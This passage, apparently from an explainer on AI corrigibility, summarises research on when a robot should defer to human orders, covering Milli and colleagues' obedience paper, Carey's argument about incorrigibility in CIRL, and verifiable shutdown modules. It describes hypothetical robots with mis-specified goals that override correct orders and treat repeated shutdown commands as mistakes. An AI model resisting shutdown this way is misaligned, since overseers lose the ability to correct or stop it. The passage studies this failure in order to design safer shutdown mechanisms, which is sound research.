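| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the robot is 70% confident, it should wait even for someone who is wrong 46% of the time. When it is 98% confident, it should wait only for someone who is wrong less than about 4% of the time. The limit falls because a more confident robot has less to learn from the person, and the person's mistakes would do more harm on average.

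*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want can do better than one that always obeys. The paper also finds that this advantage depends on the robot's model of people. If the model leaves out something people care about, the robot may override correct orders.

Ryan Carey makes a stronger objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind the off-switch game. Carey describes cases in which a programmer's error in the robot's possible goals removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. For example, if none of the goals that the robot considers gives any value to files, the robot is certain that clearing the boxes is good. This puts it in the last row of the table, where it treats an order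 to stop as a mistake, even if the order is repeated. More data may make this problem worse, because a robot that starts out unsure between several wrong goals may become nearly certain of the one that fits best, as the observer of the fair coin did, and lose its reason to defer.

Milli and colleagues suggest testing the robot's model as a partial remedy. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and records how often its model would have led it to disobey. A good model should rarely favor disobedience so early, when the robot has learned little about what people want. If the model often favors disobedience, it probably leaves something out, and the robot should go on obeying. This test can catch the missing files only if someone gives an order that involves them during the initial period.

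Carey argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend on fewer assumptions, such as a small module that engineers can verify is correct, so that the robot stops regardless of what it believes about its goal. Such a mechanism protects against errors in both the robot's map and its goals, but only if someone notices the problem in time and the robot can't interfere with the shutdown. The robot would also obey a person who is wrong, so the designer has to decide whether the person's mistakes or the robot's would be easier to correct.
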